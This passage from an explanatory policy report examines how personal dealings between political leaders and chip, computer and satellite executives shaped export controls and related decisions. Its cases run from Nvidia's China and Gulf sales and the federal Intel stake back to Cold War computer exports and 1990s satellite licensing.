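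Some large customers seem to act as though Huang's goodwill matters. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, wrote that Amazon and Google tell Huang before they announce new versions of their own AI chips. In November 2026, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reported that he had always watched closely how Nvidia divided its chips among cloud companies, which suggests that the allocation isn't automatic.

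The scarcity of the chips is also disputed. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's products had become too expensive even for major cloud companies while an "avalanche" of chip wafers and memory was on its way to Nvidia. Huang reportedly responded by financing more purchases by smaller companies. Some commentators concluded that Nvidia had created an artificial shortage, but that is speculation. Nvidia could have had more chips than its customers could pay for in one period and too few in the next. Huang can influence who waits during a shortage and who gets financing during a glut.

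Nvidia has started to do some of the government's work of vetting buyers. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* that the company announced on November 30 that a new team would assess the national security risks of its products and customers. The team's head will report to Huang.

### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Huang, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and AMD's Lisa Su were among the executives who joined him in Riyadh. On the day he arrived, BIS announced that it was dropping the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Saudi and Emirati purchases of AI chips.

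The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced that Humain would install several hundred thousand of its most advanced chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The Emirati buyer is G42, a state-backed company that planned a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that the first phase would probably use 100,000 Nvidia chips. It described Trump as having brokered the deal despite restrictions the United States had earlier imposed because of the UAE's close ties to China.

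Both companies still needed licenses to import the chips after the announcement, and both waited six months to get them. G42 used ordinary channels as well as political ones. Its negotiator, Talal Al Kaissi, traveled nearly a million miles between the two capitals to complete the deal, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain and the same number for G42, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Hours earlier, Trump had hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at an investment forum in Washington with Huang and Musk. Officials can't have done all the work in those few hours, so the timing is better evidence of a concern for publicity than of Huang's influence that day. The identical quantities are more revealing,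 because two companies with different projects would be unlikely to need exactly the same number of chips. An even split between two allied governments looks like a political decision.

The Commerce Department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Selling to Saudi Arabia carried some of the same risks as selling to the UAE. Fortune (2025) noted that Saudi firms, including the oil company Aramco, openly used Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

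| | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | G42 (UAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in May 2025 | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years | 100,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE |
| Approval in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips |
| License needed after July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Progress by late 2026 | AMD systems running; about 27,000 more Nvidia chips planned | First chips delivered; 200 megawatts expected in December |

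### License-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to the UAE government and approved companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the approved companies, along with American companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UAE also became the only member of BIS's favored country group that doesn't belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

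The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the two Emirati AI companies to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their approved status, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Exporters still need a license when they know a shipment is for a prohibited use or user. BIS also announced that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its spending on AI infrastructure with investments in the United States.

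For officials who distrust G42, the end of licensing matters more than any single approval. Government officials had argued over earlier licenses for G42 because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that such debates would no longer be possible. When no license is required, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy have no application to object to.

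BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are real American interests, but they have little to do with whether a Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi.

### What has reached the Gulf

The UAE's embassy in Washington said in May 2026, without giving a number, that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. On November 18, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no working compute at the site, but its latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts in December.

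TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AMD's chips were serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia by the end of August. Humain also has agreements with Qualcomm and Groq, so the Gulf deals have benefited several of Nvidia's competitors. Humain's plans for Nvidia chips have grown to as many as 600,000 over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, but some of those would now go to data centers in the United States. Hancock reported in November that Humain planned to start installing about 27,000 Nvidia chips by the end of the year.

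If the projects go ahead, they will use more compute than the H200 sales to China. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have the equivalent of about two million H100s by early 2028, more than twice what it expects Huawei to make in 2026 and about three and a half times the number of H200s that BIS approved for China. The site may change before then. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target.

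After Huang resigned in November 2026, analysts considered how much the deals depended on him. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals were based on agreements between governments, though "Jensen matters a lot". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. Nvidia brought Huang back five days after the article appeared, so his absence did not show how much the deals depended on him.

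### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

The most serious allegation about the Gulf deals concerns the president's family. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. They signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX, an investment company. In its July 2026 rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX.

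Democrats have linked the investment to the chip decisions. In June, IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reported that they had accused Trump of letting foreign financial interests affect national security. Elizabeth Warren repeated the charge when BIS lifted the licensing requirement. In November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the investment's timing.

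Trump has said he knows "nothing" about World Liberty, according to Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), an AI-written article. When the Journal's report appeared, a World Liberty spokesperson said Trump had no part in the transaction, and the company denied that the investment gave anyone influence over policy.

No source shows that Trump or anyone else promised chips in return for the money. The November 2025 approvals are some evidence against a trade, because Humain received as many chips as G42 without a known Saudi stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because a Saudi developer also pays to use the Trump name on buildings. Either the war with Iran or the investment could explain why the UAE got much better terms than Saudi Arabia in July 2026.

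Trump had a conflict of interest even if he never thought about World Liberty when he dealt with the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon's companies wanted something that only the American government could give them, and his money had gone into a business owned by the president's family. By comparison, Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom went to a nonprofit.

### Nvidia's agreements with South Korea and Britain

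Huang also makes agreements with national leaders when American permission is not the obstacle. On October 31, 2025, he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, and the heads of several of the country's largest companies at a summit in Gyeongju. Nvidia announced that South Korea would receive more than 260,000 of its chips.

| South Korean buyer | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Government, through domestic cloud companies | 50,000 |
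| Samsung | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 |
| Naver | 60,000 |

Four-fifths of the chips in this "national" agreement were for private companies. None of the buyers needed an American license, because South Korea is not a restricted destination. Trump caused some uncertainty a few days later when he responded to a television interviewer's questions about China by saying that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced Blackwell chips.

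South Korea didn't have to rely on Huang's friendship because Samsung and SK Group's SK Hynix make much of the fast memory that Nvidia's chips need. Each side can hurt the other by withholding supplies. A country with no such industry has less to offer and more reason to seek a personal meeting. South Korea has since used its leverage in the Gulf as well. Semafor reported that it agreed to supply computing power and energy infrastructure to Stargate UAE after Lee met the Emirati president.

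In Britain, Prime Minister Keir Starmer appeared on stage with Huang in June 2025 and promised £1 billion for public computing power. Huang returned in September for Trump's state visit and attended the royal banquet at Windsor Castle. Nvidia said that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in the country, half of them through Nscale. It also said it would invest £500 million in Nscale. Huang later told Patel that Nscale was one of the companies that had depended on Nvidia's support.

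Nvidia was both Nscale's supplier and an investor in it while the British government promoted the project as part of its national AI plans. Starmer's government had good reasons to want the data centers, but Parliament didn't vote on which companies should get the chips, and a rival cloud company without Nvidia's money or a place in the announcement would have found it harder to compete.

### ASML and the Dutch government

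ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers can make AI chips with older equipment, but the process takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Lack of access to EUV machines therefore limits how many good AI chips China can make for itself.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials spent months trying to stop the sale. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited Trump's White House in July 2019, the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the matter with the Dutch delegation. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2020 that the Americans had also given Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The license had expired at the end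 of June. Soon after the visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine.

The visit seems to have led to a decision after months of work by officials, but there is no good evidence that Trump and Rutte settled the sale between themselves. The public had little chance to judge the decision, because the Dutch government didn't announce it and it became public about six months later.

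President Joe Biden took up a related issue with Rutte at the White House on January 17, 2023. The United States had restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and it wanted Dutch and Japanese companies to follow. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding on January 27. The new Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The Dutch trade minister informed parliament in March, the government published the rule in June, and it took effect in September.

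ASML lost business both times. Its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, had argued that controls would push China to develop its own machines, much as Huang argues about Huawei. After he retired, Wennink complained that ideology, rather than facts, was driving the dispute. ASML was one of the most important companies in the Netherlands and could easily get its government's attention, but Washington had more leverage because ASML's machines contain American parts and the company makes some of their light sources in San Diego.

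The Dutch case also shows that diplomacy among leaders can make controls stricter. Rutte's officials still had to turn the 2023 understanding into a regulation with a published list of machines, so ASML knew which sales needed a license and parliament could question the minister about it. The 2019 decision concerned one machine and one customer, and left much less of a public record.

### Intel's change of fortune

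Intel, once the leading American chipmaker, was losing money in 2025 and depended on federal grants to help build factories. On August 7, Trump wrote on Truth Social that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Senator Tom Cotton had just asked Intel's board about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and about Cadence, a design software company Tan used to run, which had agreed to plead guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Tan told Intel's employees that there was misinformation about his past roles and that he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards.

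Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11, with Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Afterwards Trump called Tan's career "an amazing story". On August 22, Intel and the government announced that the government would get 433.3 million shares, or about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each.

- 433.3 million shares × $20.47 = about $8.9 billion paid
- 433.3 million shares × $24.80, the market price that day = about $10.7 billion in value

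The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a program to make chips for the military. Intel had expected to earn the grants by meeting construction and production targets. Under the deal, it would get the cash sooner, but its existing shareholders would own a smaller share of the company.

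When Trump announced the deal, he said of Tan, "He walked in wanting to keep his job." By that account, Tan went to the president to defend himself, and the government came away with a tenth of Intel. Intel also gained something, because the government has an interest in its survival and agreed not to take a board seat. But Tan was negotiating with a president who had publicly demanded his resignation four days earlier.

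The original complaint was about Tan's ties to China. The terms Intel published covered shares, grants and the government's voting rights, but not those ties. Trump may have learned something at the meeting that reassured him. If not, he dropped a security objection and accepted a financial arrangement that didn't address it.

The stake also linked the government's finances to Nvidia. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, whose share price rose sharply on the news. Huang said the administration was not involved in the deal. At the time, Nvidia was seeking permission to sell better chips to China, and its investment helped a company in which the government had just become a large shareholder. The investment also made commercial sense, because the two companies planned to design products together.

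### What recurs and what differs

In most of these cases, leaders committed themselves first and agencies worked out the legal form later. The delay varied a great deal.

| Decision | Meeting or announcement | Formal step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch controls on ASML | Biden meets Rutte, January 2023 | Dutch rule takes effect | About seven and a half months |
| Gulf chip sales | Trump's tour, May 2025 | First approvals for Humain and G42 | About six months |
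| Intel stake | Trump meets Tan, August 2025 | Agreement announced | 11 days |
| H200 sales to China | Trump's announcement, December 2025 | BIS changes its policy | About five weeks |

A longer delay gives officials time to add conditions, though they may still be unable to refuse. Dutch officials had to write a rule they could defend in parliament. G42's negotiator spent months on the security terms for its chips. With Intel, the government had less to review because it was changing the terms of grants it had already awarded, but it also gave Congress little time to object.

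These decisions involve few companies, which makes personal deals easier. A government that wants EUV machines has to deal with ASML, and one that wants the leading AI chips will usually talk to Nvidia. If there were a thousand suppliers, the government would have to write a general rule. But the leaders had different aims. Rutte and Biden restricted a company's sales, Trump expanded Nvidia's, and the Intel deal didn't concern exports.

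Under Biden, chip executives had access to senior officials but got less of what they wanted on China. In July 2023, Huang and the heads of Intel and Qualcomm met cabinet members in Washington while their industry was lobbying against further restrictions. Three months later, BIS tightened the controls anyway and extended them to the A800 and H800, chips Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. Officials may have softened some details after the meeting.

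Biden's officials also made special arrangements for particular companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 after talks that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo personally joined, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The public saw little of the security agreement behind the deal, as with Trump's Gulf agreements. But Raimondo was asking for a break with Chinese suppliers, and nobody has reported an Emirati investment in a Biden family business.

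In its last days, the Biden administration tried to rely less on such arrangements. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have given countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia a published limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with more for approved data center companies and for governments that signed agreements with Washington. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the 35,000 Blackwells that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025 would have exceeded the basic limit for the entire UAE. Companies and governments could still have negotiated, but they would have had to explain why they deserved more than the published limit.

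## How were computer and satellite exports decided before AI?

Published limits on computing power, like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, go back to the Cold War. American officials rated computers by speed and required licenses to export the fastest ones, and presidents sometimes made exceptions. In the 1990s the heads of computer and satellite companies asked President Bill Clinton to loosen the controls. He did, and Congress later reversed some of his changes. The satellite case is the closest precedent for AI chips, because it also involved political donors and a possible benefit to the Chinese military.

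### Computers for French nuclear weapons

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, then wanted fast computers to help design a hydrogen bomb. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) committed the United States to opposing new nuclear forces outside NATO. Rusk applied this policy to exports in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, writing that the government should refuse anything that would significantly help France build an independent nuclear force or would identify the United States as a major supplier. Otherwise, he wrote, it should treat France as a friend.

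Rusk found uranium easier to approve than computers. He urged quick approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because a 1959 agreement covered it and the amount would make little difference. He wasn't ready to make a recommendation on two computers, which no agreement covered.

Washington later blocked the export of Control Data's 6600, then the world's fastest computer, for the French weapons program, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The refusal was one reason President Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a program to build a French computer industry, in 1966. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), the state had hoped to create a normal industry but ended up as the program's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

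The policy gave way in the 1970s in a way that resembles the H200 decision. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the French that Washington would look sympathetically on a request for a newer Control Data machine, the 7600. The Defense Department also indicated there would be no problem, so the French ordered one. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt described what happened next to Kissinger in 1975, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. When Control Data applied for a license that July, officials at State, Commerce and the government's energy research agency balked because their written instructions still prohibited the sale. IBM was angry because the government had discouraged it from pursuing a similar order, and its vice-chairman confronted the deputy secretary of state.

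The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) records a French official raising the computer again with American officials that November, along with requests for help with missiles. In May 1976 Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that refusing would only slow the French program somewhat, and that approval might win French cooperation on limiting nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that one computer would gain that much. Kissinger also advised Gerald Ford to hold back the news until after a satisfactory state visit by the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. The Commerce Department would then handle the license.

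Ford told Giscard of his decision in the Oval Office a few days later. There was "an internal problem with IBM", he said, "but I have made the decision", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Like Trump with the H200, Ford made a promise to a foreign leader before the responsible department had issued the license. But Kissinger had first sent him a memo that described the existing policy, the case for an exception and a competitor's complaint. IBM's protest had some effect, because Kissinger proposed letting the company compete for the French order.

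### Computers for the Soviet Union

President Richard Nixon raised the speed limits on computers exported to communist countries in 1974, after an interagency study. The limit for sales under a simplified procedure rose from 8 million to 32 million bits per second, according to the CIA's *Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*. Officials would review faster machines case by case and approve them only for demonstrably peaceful uses.

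The Soviet Union wanted to buy Control Data's $13 million Cyber 76 computer for a weather-forecasting project sponsored by the United Nations. To calm fears of military use, the company offered to have its own technicians run the machine and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone changed its task. Defense Department scientists were still worried, because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model to interpret satellite data and break codes. Time reported that President Jimmy Carter favored the sale at first, then had second thoughts and passed them on to the Commerce Department, which refused the license in 1977.

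Members of Congress also pressured Carter. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist who opposed such sales, wrote that 309 congressmen had asked him to stop this one. Control Data had wanted the license for three years, but the scientists and the congressmen had the president's attention at the time of the decision.

In 1978 Carter canceled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, which wanted it for the Moscow Olympics. He was responding to the Soviet Union's sentencing of dissidents more than to the machine's military value. Earlier that month, a company spokesman quoted in Allen (1978), *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, had called the subject "too sensitive" to discuss. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and hard-liners in Congress pressed for the cancellation,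 while Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps opposed it with support from State and the Treasury. One official asked whether the Russians would really free dissidents over "a computer that they could buy from the French". JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reports that Carter told about 20 members of Congress of the decision at the White House, including Senator Henry Jackson, who had called for an embargo on the machine.

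The following year Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), published a long study of such sales, *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). McGeorge Bundy, who had received Rusk's letter about the French computers, chaired the study's advisory panel, whose members included Jan Lodal and an executive from Control Data. The study found that communist countries bought little from the West mainly because they lacked hard currency, though controls did matter for computers. It also described a middle position in the debate, which was that a communist country could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, but controls were worthwhile if they made this slower and more expensive. Much of the case against selling AI chips to China rests on the same reasoning.

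### Silicon Valley and the speed limits

By the early 1990s, the Soviet Union had collapsed and ordinary computers were catching up with the machines that export controls were meant to cover. Several well-known Silicon Valley executives had endorsed Clinton in 1992. In February 1993, a month after he took office, he met executives in California and toured Silicon Graphics, a maker of fast computers, with Vice President Al Gore. That September, Clinton wrote to the company's chief executive, Edward McCracken, that fixing export controls was one of the reasons he had run for president. Around the same time, his administration proposed raising the speed threshold for supercomputers roughly tenfold.

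Officials now rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a computer's design. In October 1995 Clinton announced a second round of changes, which sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell computers to most U.S. allies without a license. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third tier, where the limit for sales without a license depended on the buyer.

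| Limit for China and the rest of the third tier | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| From January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| Announced July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| Announced August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The executives had a good technical argument for relaxing the controls. Chips were getting faster every year, and a buyer could link several small machines to do the work of a large one. A Stanford study that the administration had commissioned concluded that the government could no longer control machines below a certain speed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the decision in 1998 and found that the study had not assessed how countries of concern might use faster computers for military purposes.

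The 1996 rules also left it to sellers to find out whether a buyer was civilian. In the fall of 1996, Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, the Russian atomic energy ministry had said it wanted supercomputers for environmental modeling, but a letter from the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, showed that the machines could help test the reliability of nuclear weapons. The letter made it harder for Washington to approve two more American machines for the ministry. IBM's Russian business had made a similar sale, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million criminal fine in 1998. A Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian use turned up at a Chinese military institute in Changsha, and the company got it back in 1997.

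Congress responded in the defense act of November 1997. A company had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce passed the notice to Defense, State, Energy and the arms control agency, and each had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the company needed a license. The act also required officials to check every such computer after delivery and made the president wait 180 days after notifying Congress before raising the limit.

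This gave the security agencies back some of the power they had lost in 1995, but the speed limit in the act soon became obsolete. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer exceeded it, and Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine. Officials had to track ordinary office equipment until the waiting period ran out, and in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. An H200 is a few hundred thousand times as fast as the computers that worried Congress in 1997, so a law that set a speed limit for AI chips would need a way to update it.

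### How satellite licensing moved to the Commerce Department

A communications satellite poses little military danger by itself, but the rocket that launches it is closely related to a long-range missile. The satellite maker's engineers have to work with the rocket's crew to fit the two together, and if the launch fails, they help find out why. American companies wanted to use China's Long March rockets because they were cheap and Western rockets were often fully booked. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, Congress banned exporting satellites for launch in China unless the president certified that a particular launch was in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton both granted these waivers.

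The State Department licensed most satellites as munitions, alongside missiles and tanks, although Bush had moved some to the Commerce Department in 1992. In August 1993, the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China for sending missile technology to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked new munitions licenses, so they stopped exports of satellites under State's control but not necessarily those under Commerce's.

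Michael Armstrong ran Hughes Electronics, the largest maker of commercial satellites. In the fall of 1993, he sent Clinton blunt letters about the business Hughes was losing and reminded him that he had supported the president's economic program. In early 1994 the administration let several satellites go ahead. Clinton later made Armstrong chairman of the President's Export Council, a group of business leaders who advise on trade. Armstrong could then lobby the president and advise him officially on the same subject.

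Bernard Schwartz, the chairman of Loral, was a much bigger political donor. In June 1994 he gave the Democratic Party $100,000, and two months later he joined Commerce Secretary Ron Brown on a trade mission to China. He gave Democratic committees more than $600,000 for the 1996 elections. Schwartz always denied asking for anything in return. Hughes gave money to both parties.

In October 1995 Armstrong, Schwartz and Daniel Tellep of Lockheed Martin jointly wrote to Clinton, asking him to move export licensing for all commercial satellites to Commerce. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that month to keep it at State. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had also opposed the move. Brown appealed to the president, and in March 1996 Clinton sided with Commerce. The Defense Department got the right to review applications and to appeal.

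Clinton gave the three executives what they had asked for, but Commerce had also wanted the change for years, and promoting exports was a large part of his economic policy. The process was also more orderly than the one for the H200. The departments argued the question, one appealed, and then the president decided.

### The failed launches and the 1998 waiver

In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a Hughes satellite on board. In February 1996 another, carrying a Loral satellite, crashed into a hillside near the launch site and killed at least six people. A month later, Clinton decided to move licensing to Commerce.

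Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover more launches. Loral led a committee of Western engineers, including some from Hughes, that examined China's explanation for the 1996 crash. The Chinese had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance system, and the committee suggested checking another. In May 1996 a Loral employee faxed the committee's report to China before the State Department had cleared it. Loral then told the government about the disclosure. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1997 that the review had harmed national security, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

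Loral needed a presidential waiver to launch another satellite, ChinaSat-8, on a Long March rocket. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, recommended approval in a February 1998 memo to Clinton, and State and Defense supported it. The memo relayed a Justice Department warning that a waiver could hurt any prosecution, since a jury might wonder why the president had approved the kind of cooperation that prosecutors were calling a crime. Loral pressed for a quick answer because its contract had deadlines. A company executive wrote to Berger that Schwartz had meant to raise the matter with him at a White House dinner for Tony Blair but had missed him in the crowd. Clinton signed the waiver on February 18.

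The New York Times published the story in April 1998. In May the House voted 364 to 54 to stop satellite exports to China, and in June it set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican.

### What the investigators found

All nine members of the Cox Committee, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved its report, and the government published a declassified version in May 1999. The committee found that Hughes and Loral had given China technical help without the necessary licenses, and that this help had made China's rockets more reliable and could benefit its missiles. The report's most sensational findings were about the theft of American nuclear warhead designs rather than satellites.

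Scholars at Stanford published a critique that December, accusing the committee of using inflammatory language and drawing conclusions that its evidence didn't support, including on how much the launch reviews had helped Chinese missiles. The committee had better access to classified material than the scholars did, but the public could see only part of that material. It is reasonably clear that the companies broke the licensing rules, but much less clear how much China's military benefited.

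Prosecutors looked separately at the donations. Charles La Bella, who led the Justice Department's task force on campaign finance, wrote in an internal memo in 1998 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton. La Bella was willing to have the White House's side investigated, and had urged Attorney General Janet Reno to appoint an independent counsel to examine Democratic fundraising, which she refused to do. But his finding concerned corruption, and a president can give a donor's arguments more attention than they deserve without committing a crime.

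The technology investigation ended without criminal charges against either company. The State Department brought civil cases under the arms export rules.

| Company | Date | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, over a different Chinese launch | June 2000 | $13 million |
| Loral | January 2002 | $20 million, including $6 million for compliance |
| Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business | March 2003 | $32 million, including $12 million for compliance |

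Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges, and Hughes and Boeing expressed regret. The settlements came six or seven years after the Loral review, too late to guide companies during the launches. ChinaSat-8 never flew on a Chinese rocket because Loral couldn't get the further approvals it needed. Loral kept the satellite in storage and eventually sold it to another operator, which launched it from French Guiana in 2008.

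### What the satellite rule cost

Congress acted before the Cox Committee reported. The defense act of October 1998 returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. The rule applied to every country, so even a British operator now needed a State Department license to buy an American satellite, and American engineers needed approval to discuss technical details with the British insurer.

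The American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, the American manufacturers' trade group. The American share of all satellite manufacturing revenue fell less, from a little over 60 percent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 percent in the mid-2000s. The revenue figures include satellites for the US government, which would not have bought them from France.

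How much of this was due to the rule is disputed. The association measured from 1995, four years before the rule took effect, and the telecommunications market collapsed after 2000. European manufacturers had also improved, with help from their governments. Customers ordered perhaps 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change the shares considerably.

Estimates of lost sales vary too. The association put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a government survey published in 2007, companies attributed an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls between 2003 and 2006. That is less than a third of the association's annual figure, even though the companies had every reason to complain. The survey may have missed customers who never asked an American company for a price. It also found that compliance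 was a heavier burden for small parts suppliers than for large manufacturers. Few of those suppliers had written to the president about launching in China.

A French competitor provides the clearest evidence that the rule drove away business. Alcatel Space, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite to avoid American parts and advertised it as free of the American arms rules. China bought several and launched them on its own rockets. The rule therefore encouraged a European company to do without American suppliers while China still got satellites. However, some of these satellites did contain American parts. Aeroflex, an American components company, paid $8 million in 2013 to settle charges over unlicensed exports, and Thales stopped offering the design.

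The Defense and State Departments told Congress in 2012 that most commercial satellites could be removed from the munitions list without harming national security. The defense act that President Barack Obama signed in January 2013 let him return them to Commerce Department control. The new rules took effect in 2014, after 15 years of restrictions on sales to allies. Congress kept the bans on exporting satellites to China and launching them there.

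### Satellites and AI chips compared

| | Satellites | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the executives wanted | Licensing by Commerce, and waivers for Chinese launches | Permission to sell the H20, the H200 and Blackwell to China |
| Money | Schwartz's donations to the president's party | Nvidia's $25 million for the ballroom, and a 25 percent charge on H200 sales |
| Known objections | State, Defense and intelligence agencies in 1995, Justice in 1998 | Rubio and others over Blackwell, and reportedly other departments over some H200 licenses |
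| Order of events | Departments argued, then the president decided | The president announced the H200 sales, then BIS changed its policy |
| Main security risk | Advice that could improve missiles | The product itself, wherever someone uses it |
| Foreign competition | Strong, from Europe | Weaker, mainly from Huawei |
| What China received | Help after failed launches, but not ChinaSat-8 | Few H200s, mostly because Beijing blocked them |
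| Criminal charges against the main companies | None | None by early December 2026 |

Schwartz's money went to Clinton's party and helped him win an election. Nvidia's gift for the ballroom did not help win an election, but it was about 40 times as large as Schwartz's donations for 1996, without adjusting for inflation.

The satellite decisions are also better documented than the H200 decision. The 1989 law required the president to sign a separate waiver for each project and report it to Congress. Clinton's staff therefore had to write down the reasons, and the Justice Department's objection went into the file. When Congress investigated, it could read what Clinton had known. No law required Trump to sign anything comparable before he announced the H200 sales, and Huang deleted his messages.

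The satellite case is a poor guide to AI chip controls in one respect. The harm came from conversations between engineers, which Congress could have addressed by forbidding Chinese launches and policing technical advice. Instead, it restricted satellite sales to all countries, which did little about the original problem and caused considerable damage elsewhere. With AI chips, the sale itself is the problem, so restricting sales to China at least addresses it. For the current bills, the satellite case is a stronger argument against strict controls on chip sales to allies.

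Foreign buyers would also find American AI chips harder to replace than American satellite parts. Alcatel needed only a few years to design a satellite without most of those parts, while Huawei is still well behind Nvidia even with the Chinese government's support.

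## What happened when telephone and arms companies had access to leaders?

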